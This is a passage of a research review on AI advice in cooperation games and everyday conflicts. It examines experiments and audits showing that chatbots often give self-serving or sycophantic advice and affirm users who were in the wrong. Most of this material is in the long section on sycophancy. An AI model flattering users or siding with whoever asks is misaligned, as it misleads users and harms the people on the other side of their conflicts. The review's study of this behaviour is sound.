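Atella-Suri and Kube also checked what advice an AI user would have received. Posing as a participant, they described each game 100 times each to ChatGPT 5.3 Instant and Gemini 3 Fast. In the public goods game, ChatGPT recommended giving nothing in 95 chats. Gemini recommended giving nothing in 43 and giving all 20 tokens in 54. Someone who suspects that a ChatGPT user is getting self-serving advice is therefore probably right, but a Gemini user is slightly more likely to be advised to give everything.

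In the weakest-link game, ChatGPT recommended 0 hours in 81 chats and 20 hours in 11, while Gemini recommended 20 hours in 95. Giving 20 hours is worthwhile only if there is at least a 62.5% chance that all three other players will do the same. If all three follow an AI's recommendation and are equally likely to use either model, each has a 53% chance of being told to give 20 hours. The chance that all three are told this is only 15%, so a careful player who learned this would put in less effort.

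Some of ChatGPT's advice was plainly bad for the user. When asked how many hours to put in for each possible minimum among the other players, ChatGPT recommended 0 hours for every minimum in 53% of chats. If the others all put in 20 hours, a player who follows that advice earns 20 coins instead of 32 and leaves everyone else with nothing. The danger in a coordination problem is that other people's advisers are incompetent or inconsistent, and selfishness has little to do with it.

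### When players know who has AI help

People often know that a particular person has an AI assistant. In *The Impact of Asymmetric AI Assistance on Decision-Making in Social Dilemmas*, Shen, Karpus and colleagues (2025) gave one player in a pair a chatbot that used Llama 3 8B, a small open model, and told both players who had it. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player earned 20 points if both cooperated and 10 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 30 and the other player earned nothing.

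Unassisted players cooperated 34% of the time with an AI-assisted partner, compared with 36% for players in the same position when neither had AI. The experiment was too small to establish that this contradicts the result from Bonn. A 22% relative drop, as in the public goods game, would have lowered cooperation from 36% to 28%, and comparing 44 pairs with 50 pairs would usually not detect a drop of that size.

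The assisted players changed more, cooperating 28% of the time compared with 48% without AI. Shen and colleagues correctly report that this difference is not significant by the usual standard (p is about 0.08), but a 20-point drop is hardly evidence that AI help leaves cooperation unchanged. The assisted players' choices matched the chatbot's suggestions 63% of the time in this game.

Shen and colleagues have limited evidence for their conclusion that unassisted players saw AI-assisted ones as more competitive and less warm. In the prisoner's dilemma, unassisted players rated AI-assisted people as more competitive than the assisted players did (0.69 compared with 0.56). But this may be because people rate their own group more kindly, and ratings from pairs with AI did not differ reliably from ratings from pairs without it.

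The finding on warmth comes from a trust game. An investor either settles for 10 points each or trusts a second player, the dealer, who can then split 30 points equally or keep them all. When the dealer had AI, investors rated dealers' warmth at 0.47 on average, and dealers rated investors' at 0.65. When neither had AI, the ratings were 0.50 and 0.68. The gap was 0.18 in both cases, so the game itself is probably the cause, since only the dealer can exploit the other player.

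Players objected to unequal access in one case, when the dealer had the AI. They rated the trust game's fairness at 64 out of 100 when neither player had AI, 67 when the investor had it and 53 when the dealer had it. They may have disliked giving the dealer an assistant because the dealer already has the final say over the money.

The reaction is easier to detect when an AI makes the decision itself, although that is delegation, not advice. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025), 2,905 people played five two-player games in which ChatGPT sometimes decided for one player. That player still received the earnings, so treating the AI badly cost a person money. When ChatGPT decided for the other player, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 56% to 49%, and trust in the trust game fell from 74% to 62%.

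People reacted in much the same way whether the other player had chosen to delegate to ChatGPT or the computer had imposed it at random. They seem to have reacted more to ChatGPT's involvement than to the other player's decision to delegate. Their reactions also did not improve when ChatGPT followed the other player's stated preferences, such as "altruism" over "selfishness".

When participants couldn't tell whether a person or ChatGPT was deciding, they behaved much as they did towards people. They had not overlooked ChatGPT, since they expected others to delegate to it, and 41% of decisions were delegated. By contrast, the mere possibility of AI use lowered cooperation in the Bonn study. One difference is that, in the study by Dvorak and colleagues, participants who knew when ChatGPT was deciding made two choices side by side, one for a human partner and one for ChatGPT, which may have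 encouraged them to treat the two differently. Just before participants in Bonn chose, the researchers drew attention to AI in another way, by forbidding them to use it. Dvorak and colleagues had far more participants, so their result is a good reason not to assume that vague suspicion always does harm.

People delegated slightly more decisions to AI when the other player would not know (41%) than when the other player would (38%). If AI users expect others to treat them worse for it, some won't disclose their use, and everyone else will have less reason to believe that any given person decided alone.

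### Passing on a message written by AI

A person can also use AI to persuade the group. *Coordination and Leadership* (Bigoni and Paoli, 2023) describes an experiment in which leaders of five-person groups write a message urging the others to choose the highest effort in a game similar to the weakest-link game. The leaders then see a message ChatGPT wrote for the same purpose and choose which to send. The followers know whether the leader or ChatGPT wrote it. Bigoni and Paoli predicted that followers would put in less effort after ChatGPT's message, partly because they would expect less effort from each other.

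The registry entry, last updated in January 2026, contains no results, and Paoli's *Working Papers* lists the paper as submitted. The results will need careful interpretation because leaders choose their message. A leader who prefers ChatGPT's version may be a weak writer or may have little confidence in the group. Followers who see that choice could reasonably take it as a sign of low commitment, even if they have nothing against AI. Bigoni and Paoli planned to have other people rate the messages without knowing the source, which should at least show whether the leaders' own messages and ChatGPT's were equally persuasive.

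A related experiment suggests that people may discount AI-written promises without ignoring them. Bogliacino, Buonanno and colleagues (2023), in *Trust in times of AI*, studied a trust game with 1,082 people in which the player being trusted can first send a promise. In one condition, that player could pick a promise written by ChatGPT, and both players knew this. Promises became more common, but people believed the AI-written ones less. These effects roughly cancelled out, so overall trust was about the same as when people wrote every message themselves.

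Less trustworthy players were no more likely to use ChatGPT's promises, so the extra doubt was a poor guide to who would break a promise. Players who sent no message were trusted less, perhaps because silence is harder to excuse when a ready-made promise is so easy to send.

### Blame for following selfish advice

People may treat someone who acted selfishly more leniently if an adviser recommended the selfish choice. Leib and colleagues tested this with the choice between keeping 100 points and keeping 60 while 40 went to carbon offsets. A representative sample of 633 Americans evaluated the choices. For each choice, an evaluator could spend up to 20 of their own 70 points, and each point spent took 3 from the person who made the choice. Evaluators knew which option the advice recommended and whether a person or GPT-4 wrote it, but they did not read the advice itself.

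| Advice received | Points spent punishing the selfish choice | Points spent punishing the generous choice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.41 | 1.92 |
| Selfish, from a person | 4.35 | 2.24 |
| Selfish, from GPT-4 | 4.33 | 2.21 |
| Generous, from a person | 6.21 | 1.71 |
| Generous, from GPT-4 | 6.03 | 1.74 |

People punished a selfish choice about a fifth less when it followed selfish advice and about an eighth more when it went against generous advice. Whether the advice came from a person or GPT-4 made no detectable difference, although Leib and colleagues had expected a person's advice to excuse selfishness more. For selfish advice, the 95% confidence interval rules out a difference in punishment of more than about a third of a point between the two sources.

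The pattern partly reflects a general dislike of people who ignore advice. Evaluators punished generous people half a point more if they had rejected selfish advice than if they had followed generous advice. The gap was larger for selfish people, who were punished 1.8 points more if they had ignored generous advice than if they had followed selfish advice, so the content of the advice also mattered.

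Having selfish advice as an excuse saved people little money. People who chose selfishly lost an average of 16 of their 100 points without advice, 13 after selfish advice and 18 after generous advice. Someone who chose generously without advice ended up with about 54 points, so selfishness still paid roughly 30 points more, whatever the advice. A person who cares only about money would therefore choose selfishly even without the excuse, and would not follow generous advice just to avoid the extra punishment.

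Evaluators also divided the responsibility on the same scale as in the die-rolling experiment, where higher numbers mean more responsibility for the adviser. When selfish people had followed selfish advice, the average rating was 38 for a human adviser and 36 for GPT-4. When they had ignored generous advice from a person, the average was 16. Evaluators therefore held the advice recipient mainly responsible in every case, but they assigned more than a third of the responsibility to a chatbot when its selfish advice was followed. The 2-point difference between human and AI advisers is statistically significant but small, and Leib and colleagues treat it as exploratory.

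Every evaluator judged all ten combinations of advice and behaviour. This makes small differences easier to detect, but it also encourages people to compare cases they would normally never see together. When someone skips the cleaning and blames a chatbot's advice, for example, their flatmates hear only that excuse and can't compare it with a case where the chatbot advised doing the cleaning.

The people in this experiment also had not asked for the advice. Someone who consults a chatbot chooses when to ask and how to describe the situation, and others may also blame them for those choices. Leib and colleagues cite court cases in which lawyers chose to rely on AI tools for their filings and were still fined $1,000 to $15,000, though those cases concern carelessness more than selfishness.

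## Sycophancy: audits and experiments on assistants that side with the user

In most of the games with chatbots, researchers decided in advance which choice the adviser would encourage. An ordinary assistant isn't told which choice to encourage, and its answer may depend on what the user already seems to want.

Sycophantic advice is therefore different from self-serving advice. Suppose one flatmate writes, "I might clean the bathroom, though it isn't my turn", and another writes, "I don't see why I should clean this week." A sycophantic assistant agrees with both, so its advice is group-serving in the first chat and self-serving in the second. The assistants that Møller and colleagues instructed to promote selfishness would have argued against cleaning in both chats.

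If as many users lean towards cooperating as towards free-riding, sycophancy could strengthen both leanings without changing the average contribution. It may still do more harm than good, because people who ask about a conflict usually give their own side of it, and an assistant that accepts their account tends to accept their judgement of the other person too.

### Measuring advice that repeats the first answer

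The weight of advice can't measure this kind of influence, because the measure is undefined when the advice matches the person's first answer. If a public goods player plans to contribute 5 tokens and an assistant replies that 5 sounds fair, the weight can't be calculated, even though the assistant may have stopped the player from reconsidering and giving 10.

As an invented example of what to look for instead, suppose 100 people plan to skip the cleaning. Without advice, 30 of them reconsider and clean. If an assistant endorses their plan, only 10 do. The match rate is then 90%, but 70 of those 90 would have skipped the cleaning anyway. The advice effect is therefore 20 percentage points, and it comes entirely from people keeping to their original plan when they would otherwise have reconsidered.

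Researchers can detect this effect by recording how sure people are and whether they change their plans. They also need a comparison group, and their choice of group affects the estimate. For example, if a candid assistant would have persuaded 50 people to clean, the two assistants would differ by 40 points, but only 20 of those points would be due to sycophancy.

### How often assistants approve

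*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) is the largest study of sycophancy in personal advice. The researchers first measured how often 11 language models, including GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and seven open models, approved of what users had done or planned to do. Another language model sorted the replies, and the researchers calculated what share of those that took a clear position explicitly affirmed the user's action.

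| Texts from users | Number of texts | Approval by people | Average approval by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests for advice | 3,027 | 39% | 87% |
| Reddit posts whose authors were in the wrong, according to readers | 2,000 | 0% | 51% |
| Statements describing harmful, dishonest or illegal actions | 6,560 | No comparison | 47% |

The headline result is that AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This wording understates the gap on ordinary requests for advice, where the models approved more than twice as often as people, a difference of 48 percentage points. The 49 appears to be the average of three such differences (48, 51 and 47 points). However, the models' 87% approval rate on ordinary requests excludes replies without a clear verdict, which were common. For a typical model, the rate is based on 885 of the 3,027 requests.

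The Reddit posts come from r/AmITheAsshole, a forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the poster behaved badly. One poster had left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. According to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*, the top-voted human reply said that visitors should take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the poster's intention to clean up "commendable".

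The human approval rate for these posts is 0% because Cheng and colleagues picked posts that readers had condemned. Tossing a coin to judge each post would give an approval rate of about 50%, so the models' average of 51% could reflect either poor judgement or a bias towards the user. Adding posts that readers had cleared would help tell the two apart. The average also describes no particular assistant well, because the models differed widely. The Decoder gives approval rates of 18% for Gemini and 79% for Qwen.

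### What approval did to users

Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being in one of four conflicts adapted from Reddit, in which readers had blamed the poster but GPT-4o had not. They then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their conduct. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI over eight turns. The sycophantic version of the AI approved about as often as leading commercial assistants.

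Afterwards, participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they felt they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising or changing their behaviour. The table shows how ratings after sycophantic replies differed from ratings after critical ones.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like wording | 804 | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
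| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict. After critical replies, 75% of the letters contained an apology or an admission of fault, compared with 50% after sycophantic replies.

Both effects were smaller for real conflicts. People imagining someone else's quarrel have no history with the other person, so they may rely mostly on the adviser's verdict. In those experiments, a sycophantic reply may have done more to create an opinion than to strengthen one. The live chat is closer to the situation of the flatmate with a grievance, and the effect on repair there was about half a point.

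Neither the warmth of the wording nor the label detectably changed these two ratings. Participants trusted a reply less if they thought it came from an AI rather than a person, but it influenced them just as much. Leib and colleagues' participants also followed advice to lie regardless of its source. Sycophancy had a stronger effect on people who considered the adviser objective, and many participants described the sycophantic AI as "fair" or "honest".

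Sycophantic replies may have influenced people partly because they mentioned the other person's perspective less often. A flatmate who isn't prompted to think about the others cleaning the bath has one less reason to take a turn. But this analysis was exploratory, and a reply that criticises someone's conduct almost has to mention the person they hurt, so the effects of the two are hard to separate.

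The experiments cannot show how much harm approval does compared with no advice, because every participant heard either approval or criticism. Criticism may have made people more willing to apologise while approval changed little. Cheng and colleagues report that participants often took neutral replies as approval, which makes a neutral adviser hard to build. But a group that thought about the conflict for a few minutes without advice would have provided a baseline.

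The ratings also measure intentions, and nobody observed whether participants in the live chats later apologised to the real person. Nobody established who had been at fault in those conflicts either, so some participants who came away surer of themselves may have been right. In the imagined conflicts, the standard for fault was the opinion of Reddit voters, who may judge fault differently from other people.

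### Comparing assistants with strangers or friends

In a July 2026 letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University accepts that the experiments show a causal effect but questions the human standard used for comparison. Meng writes that people flatter each other too, and that highly rated online comments may be a poor guide to how they talk face to face (quoted in Simanaitis, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, 2026). Meng also warns that a less agreeable assistant could seem less empathetic, which might put people off using it.

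In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues agree that no single human standard is right, because people use AI as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider, sometimes all at once. They used judgements from people with no stake in the conflict because many users see AI as neutral. The results held when they used paid online judges instead of Reddit voters. They leave open whether close friends would side with the user more or less than strangers.

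Meng's objection applies to the audit more than to the experiments, which compared two kinds of reply and needed no human standard. The objection matters for judging what chatbots change in practice, because that depends on whom people asked before. A flatmate who used to complain to a loyal friend may have heard just as much approval, and would lose less by switching to a chatbot than one who used to ask a neutral neighbour.

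### From users' approval to training

Participants liked the adviser that made them less willing to apologise. They rated sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and trusted the AI more, both in its competence (6% to 8%) and in its integrity (6% to 9%). Cheng and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which users reward flattery, developers train on those rewards, and the next model flatters more. The evidence for each link differs:

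| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Users rate sycophantic replies higher | Measured in all three experiments |
| Users return to a sycophantic assistant | Measured only as a stated intention, 13% higher |
| Developers train on users' approval | Admitted by OpenAI for an update in 2025 |
| Training on approval makes a model more sycophantic | Measured in small open models, with mixed results |

The OpenAI case is the clearest example of the loop in a commercial product. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become excessively agreeable, and The Decoder reports that the company admitted relying too heavily on short-term user feedback. The withdrawal also shows that a developer can notice the problem and reverse it.

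Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested the last link in three families of open models whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training. A model learns first to predict ordinary text, then to imitate example answers, and finally from pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. Approval shapes training most directly in the third stage.

Most of the models' sycophancy was present before the third stage of training, in which they learned from preferences. On a benchmark of flattering advice, they scored between 41% and 53% after the first stage and between 75% and 84% after the second. The third stage raised one model's score by 4 points and slightly lowered the other two. Across three benchmarks, it increased sycophancy in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

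This is good evidence that removing approval from the third stage would not be enough. It is weaker evidence about a company that trains on millions of clicks from its own users, because these models had only 3 to 8 billion parameters and their developers used openly available training data. Approval could also have influenced the models indirectly at an earlier stage, if some of the example answers came from chatbots trained on users' ratings. Yang and colleagues attribute more of the responsibility to developers' choice of examples than to users' preferences.

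### Do people want an adviser who disagrees?

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, November 2026) seems to contradict the finding that people prefer agreement. The researchers gave 121 people in the United States and Britain a questionnaire about their values, then showed them eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or stay home to prepare for a presentation. Three AI advisers replied to each dilemma, and participants picked the one they would want to ask about a similar decision.

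The questionnaire determined what each adviser recommended. For a participant who valued caring for others more than achievement, the replies and choices looked like this:

| Recommendation | Reason | Share of choices, all participants |
|---|---|---|
| Stay home | Caring for a friend includes not overextending yourself | 40% |
| Go to the party | Being there shows that you care | 31% |
| Go to the party | Turning up strengthens your reputation | 29% |

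The most popular adviser appealed to the participant's values but recommended the opposite of what those values seemed to favour. It led the adviser that matched the participant in both values and recommendation by 8.3 percentage points (95% CI 2.7 to 13.7). Park and colleagues suggest that people may welcome an alternative as long as it rests on reasons they share.

A simpler explanation is that participants picked an adviser that agreed with their actual view, choosing at random if two advisers recommended the same thing. Park and colleagues inferred that view from the questionnaire instead of asking participants what they would do in the dilemmas, and someone who values friendship may still want to stay home before an important presentation. If the questionnaire predicted participants' views correctly 60% of the time, the dissenting adviser would get 40% of the choices and the other two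 30% each, almost exactly the observed result. The dissenting adviser would come first because it was the only one recommending its option, while the other two split their supporters.

The results offer some further support for this explanation. If shared reasons attracted people, the second adviser in the table should have clearly beaten the third, since both recommended the same action. The difference was only 1.9 points and could easily be chance. Still, some participants may have wanted a challenge. Asking participants for their own decision before showing them the advice would settle this.

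The two studies can both be right, even if people do like dissent. Participants in the live chats rated an AI that had just judged their past conduct, and such criticism can hurt more than an argument for missing a party, which doesn't accuse anyone. Park's participants also saw all the replies side by side, so they could enjoy an unexpected argument without giving up the reassuring one, while a chatbot user normally gets only one reply.

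The preference for the dissenting adviser also weakened when participants considered the same advisers for new tasks, such as handling a conflict with someone close. The balance between that adviser and the one that agreed on both counts shifted by 12.9 points towards agreement, leaving no adviser reliably ahead. All the choices were hypothetical, and Park and colleagues did not measure whether any advice changed a decision. Their study is therefore weak evidence that ordinary users would seek out an assistant that contradicts them, and it doesn't show whether they would follow its advice.

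### Asking about the same conflict from both sides

An assistant may approve of a user because it judges the user to be right, or because it sides with whoever is asking. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) tests for the second with 1,000 pairs of accounts, each pair describing the same conflict. One account came from a Reddit poster whom readers had judged not at fault, and the other told the story from the opposing side. The assistant had to say whether the writer was at fault, without explaining why. The table shows how often it said neither writer was at fault, in the app ordinary users see (tested in May 2026) and through the interface programmers use.

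| Assistant | Consumer app | Programmers' interface |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 45% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 43% | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38% | 22% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 21% | 11% |

Three of the four assistants were more accommodating in the app than through the API, while DeepSeek was much less so. Researchers mostly use the API, so many audits may understate the sycophancy that the public encounters. Klem and Peters could not identify which features of the apps caused the differences, but they cite evidence that training a model to sound warmer can make it more sycophantic.

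Tossing a coin for each account would clear both writers in 25% of pairs. Three of the apps cleared both much more often than that, and Gemini's did so slightly less often. Counting the pairs in which an app condemned both writers would help separate a bias towards the user from random error.

Klem and Peters treat clearing both sides as inconsistent, which isn't always fair. Neither of the two available answers allowed for nobody being to blame. The two accounts may also stress different facts, so a sensible person who read them one at a time might be persuaded by each.

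In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) removed the second problem by showing the model both accounts at once. They wrote up 60 disputes, including one between room-mates about whether to wash the dishes straight after dinner or leave them to soak overnight. They changed only which account was labelled "my side" and which "their side", and the order of the accounts. A fair judge would back the same person in every version.

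Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, leaned towards the user in all 60 disputes. GPT-4.1 did so on average but leaned against the user in a minority of them. The average size of its shift was 9.34 on a log-odds scale. In a dispute it would otherwise have judged even, a shift of that size would move its probability of backing the early dishwasher from about 1% when the other person asks to about 99% when the early dishwasher asks.

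Telling GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic made it overcorrect and become biased against the user. It worked better to show the model the verdict of a fresh copy of itself, which had judged the dispute with the two parties labelled "Person D" and "Person Q" and didn't know which one was the user. GPT-4.1 adopted that verdict 79% of the time, though slightly more often when the verdict favoured the user.

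Users may also get more agreement when an assistant has more information about them, as *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) reports for requests for personal advice. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) reports that in moral dilemmas, models accommodate opinions near their own but resist more distant ones. A flatmate who wants to skip one cleaning turn may therefore find support more easily than one who wants to stop cleaning altogether.

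For dilemma games, the nearest equivalent is Atella-Suri and Kube's audit, in which ChatGPT nearly always recommended contributing nothing and Gemini's advice was split. The requests didn't mention what the user wanted to do, so the audit measured the assistants' default advice, not their sycophancy. Adding "I'm inclined to give everything" to half of the requests and "I'm inclined to keep everything" to the rest would test both. If ChatGPT were mainly sycophantic, its advice should follow the user's stated inclination.

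Other researchers let models play such games themselves. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that models trained to reason step by step contributed less to a public good. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that models' cooperation differs by developer and generation. These results are only weak evidence of the advice a model would give, since one that contributes little itself might still advise a person to contribute.

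### What developers ask of their assistants

Developers also publish rules for how assistants should treat users and other people. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. An earlier version, introduced in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, balanced the user's autonomy against precautions to avoid facilitating harm, and made a warm and empathetic style the default.

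OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). The foundation is faithfulness to human intent, and the others are harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. An assistant should serve what people value and ordinarily treat their instructions as the clearest sign of that. A user who asks how to get out of cleaning may also value getting on with their flatmates, so an assistant can be faithful to the user without endorsing their first plan.

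The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude relies more on roles. Claude acts for its "principals", including the user, but should still consider the wellbeing of others. In a negotiation, for example, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing that side's interests. Claude is also instructed not to flatter.

Under both documents, the assistant should avoid harming the absent flatmate, but it works for the user and may help the user argue for fewer chores. Even an assistant that followed its rules perfectly would therefore sometimes give advice that serves the user's own interests. Both documents also ask for honesty, so it should not tell users they are in the right when it has good reason to think otherwise. Klem and Peters' results suggest that the assistants of spring 2026 often fell short of this standard. Their audit came before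 OpenAI's October revision, so it cannot show whether the new wording helped.

### When both flatmates ask an assistant

Suppose two flatmates quarrel about the dishes, and each asks an assistant about it separately. If the assistant tells one of them, "You did nothing wrong", how much should that person conclude from that?

Klem and Peters' figures put an upper limit on how sure users should be of their innocence after an app clears them. ChatGPT's app cleared both writers in 45% of pairs, so it cleared the writer at fault at least that often. Even if it never blamed an innocent writer, a user who first thought they were equally likely to be innocent or at fault should be at most 1 ÷ 1.45, or 69%, sure of their innocence after being cleared. The same calculation gives 83% for Gemini's app. These limits assume that the Reddit verdict is correct and that exactly one person is to blame.

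Users who read more into the reply can make the quarrel worse. With the payoffs of Aumann's game of chicken, each flatmate gets 6 points if both give way and nothing if both hold out. If only one gives way, that flatmate gets 2 points and the other gets 7. A flatmate who thinks the other will give way with probability *p* expects 2 + 4*p* points from giving way and 7*p* from holding out, so holding out is better when *p* is above two thirds.

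Suppose both flatmates start with *p* = 0.6, so both would give way. Then an assistant tells each of them that they are in the right. Each concludes that the other will probably see this too, and raises *p* to 0.7. Both now hold out, and each gets 0 points instead of 6. If only one of them had asked an assistant, that person would have held out while the other gave way, and earned 7 points. A sycophantic assistant can therefore benefit one user at the other person's expense, but leave both worse off when both use one.

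The mistake depends on neither flatmate knowing about the other's chat. A flatmate who learned that the other had received the same reassurance would have reason to lower *p*, because a person who feels vindicated is less likely to back down. Aumann's mediator avoids the deadlock by coordinating what the two players hear, while separate assistants that each side with their own user make deadlock more likely.

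In Cheng and colleagues' letters, 25% of writers did not apologise or admit fault after critical replies, compared with 50% after sycophantic replies. If two flatmates behaved like these writers and decided independently, the chance that neither would apologise or admit fault would rise from about 6% with critical replies to 25% with sycophantic ones. This is only an illustration, because real flatmates react to each other and are rarely both as clearly at fault as the people in the imagined conflicts.

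The flatmates could instead each write an account and paste both into a single chat, labeled Person D and Person Q. The chat would then not show which of them is the user, so the assistant could not side with either for that reason. It could still misjudge the dispute, and it could not account for facts that both of them left out, but both flatmates would at least read the same answer.

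## Trials and records of advice in everyday use

In everyday life, people ask chatbots about their own problems and live with the results. Researchers have less control over these decisions than over those in a game, and they rarely know what each possible action would have led to.

Many people ask for this kind of help. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) draws on consumer surveys and usage data to estimate that up to 20% of chatbot users regularly seek personal advice. That includes advice on health and careers, so the share who regularly ask about a conflict with someone else is probably well below 20%. Usage figures also can't measure how often the advice changed what people did.

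### A trial with people's own problems

In July 2025, Luettgau and colleagues, most of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, recruited 2,302 adults who broadly matched the UK population. Most participants chose a health, career or relationship problem and discussed it with GPT-4o in a single 20-minute conversation. A control group talked to the chatbot about a hobby or interest. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of participants returned and reported whether they had followed the chatbot's advice.

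Of those who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group, a difference of 16 percentage points (95% interval: 10 to 22). Luettgau and colleagues report the relative difference, a 27% increase.

None of these figures measures the effect of advice, because the control group also received advice. The chatbot made about 0.4 suggestions per exchange even when the topic was a hobby. The 16-point gap is therefore a difference in how often people followed two kinds of recommendation. Someone who talks to a colleague about an unfair split of the work, as the chatbot suggested, may also have already been planning that conversation for weeks.

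Some participants may have said they followed the advice to please the researchers, or because they remembered their behaviour as better than it was. The control group helps with this problem, because if it happened equally often in both groups, it would inflate both percentages without creating a difference between them. But people may feel more pressure to report progress on a real problem than on a hobby.

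Two results offer some evidence on whether the advice changed people's plans. Participants who said right after the chat that they intended to follow the advice were much more likely to report doing so, as one would expect if they mostly acted on suggestions they already liked. But they were also somewhat more likely to follow advice that surprised them, and surprising advice is less likely to match what they already planned to do. Both results are correlations, and people eager to change something in their lives may be more open to surprising ideas.

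### Personal details, stakes and flattery

In the trial's most informative comparison, both groups discussed personal problems with a chatbot, but Luettgau and colleagues randomly gave some of the chatbots the participant's demographic details, questionnaire scores and answers to questions about the problem. This personalisation raised the share of participants who reported following the advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. Instructions to give more concrete advice, or to put more emphasis on safety, made no detectable difference.

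A chatbot that knows more about someone can give them more useful advice, but it can also suggest steps they were already likely to take. Either would raise the share who say they followed the advice, so the effect of personalisation is real but hard to interpret. It is also small compared with the number of people who followed the advice whether or not it was personalised.

People followed advice most often when their problem was moderately serious. Even among those with the most serious problems, 62% said they had followed it. Luettgau and colleagues also used a language model to rate how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming the main recommendation was. They found no reliable link between these ratings and whether people followed the advice, and they warn that users may not become more careful when the stakes are higher.

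That warning is reasonable, but the evidence for it is limited. The estimate was in the direction of less compliance at higher stakes, and its interval only just included zero. The participants also chose what to discuss, and someone who wants to make a major change may seek out advice that supports it. A high-stakes recommendation also doesn't necessarily involve a sacrifice for others. A career change, for example, may take months of work, but the person who makes it usually expects to benefit.

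The trial provides even less evidence about whether people prefer self-serving or group-serving advice. Participants followed advice about health somewhat more often than advice about careers, with relationships in between, but Luettgau and colleagues did not classify the advice by whom it favoured. A participant who followed a suggestion to apologise to a sister and one who followed a suggestion to stop lending a sister money would both count as following relationship advice.

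Luettgau and colleagues used a language model to score the chatbot's replies for five aspects of sycophancy: excessive agreement, flattery, avoiding disagreement, telling users what they wanted to hear and seeking their approval. The combined score had no detectable link with following the advice. When they later looked at the five aspects separately, people whose chatbot flattered them or sought their approval more were more likely to say they had followed its advice.

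These later tests were exploratory, and testing five parts makes a chance result more likely. Users may also have prompted the flattery, for example by describing a plan they were proud of. Cheng and colleagues assigned replies at random in their experiments on flattering advice, so those experiments are better evidence of cause and effect. The two results don't conflict, since a chatbot can make someone surer of a plan without making them more likely to follow its suggestions.

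Participants who said they had followed the advice reported a greater improvement in well-being than those who had not, but this was equally true in the control group, who had discussed a hobby. After two to three weeks, people who had discussed a personal problem were no better off than the control group. The high rate of compliance therefore does not show that the advice was particularly good for them.

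### Where people turn for advice

Each person in the UK trial had one conversation, but many users return to the same assistant day after day. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) studied 992 people who discussed relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days, including how to set boundaries and repair a strained relationship. One group's chatbot had no personal information about them, another's received summaries of the earlier conversations, and a third's received a profile based on a long questionnaire.

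Before and after the five days, participants rated how comfortable they would be asking different advisers for help. By the end, they were most comfortable asking the chatbot. Adjusted for earlier ratings, comfort was about 0.6 points lower for friends and subject experts than for the chatbot, and about 1.3 points lower for acquaintances. In two of the three groups, participants had become less comfortable asking other people. In the third group, whose chatbot had the questionnaire profile, comfort with asking friends and experts stayed about the same.

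This could matter a good deal in a shared flat, because a friend may know the other flatmates and remember that they did the cleaning last month. But Akbulut and colleagues measured comfort, not whether participants later asked their friends for less advice.

Every group used a chatbot, so the study cannot show that the chatbot caused the change. Thinking about difficult relationships for five days might make people more reluctant to confide in others, even if they used a diary instead. About one in ten of those who finished the first session dropped out before the end. If people who disliked the chatbot were more likely to leave, the remaining ratings would be more favourable than those of the whole group. Dropout was similar across the three groups, so it is less of a problem for comparisons between them.

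One of those comparisons seems to contradict the UK trial. After the first session, people with personalised chatbots were less willing to accept and act on the advice than people with the ordinary one, by 0.34 to 0.39 points. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may find it intrusive when a chatbot seems to know them too soon. However, the effect was almost as large for the chatbot with a memory, whose memory was empty on the first day, as for the other personalised chatbot. Akbulut and colleagues also note that both personalised chatbots had extra instructions for tailoring their replies, which may have changed the advice itself.

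The gap narrowed by about half by the fifth day for the group with the questionnaire profile, according to a rough calculation from the estimated trends. The UK chatbot, by contrast, had details of the problem the person wanted to discuss, and the UK researchers asked about actions taken weeks later. Knowing about the problem may make advice more useful, while general facts about someone's personality may add little.

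People also seem to pay some attention to the reasons given for advice. Akbulut and colleagues cite an experiment by Landes and colleagues (2026) in which people adopted an AI's moral advice less often when its justification was bad. Krügel and colleagues had found that moral advice worked equally well with and without reasons. Both findings can be true if people rarely need a reason to follow advice but notice a poor one.

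### Routes that cost the driver time

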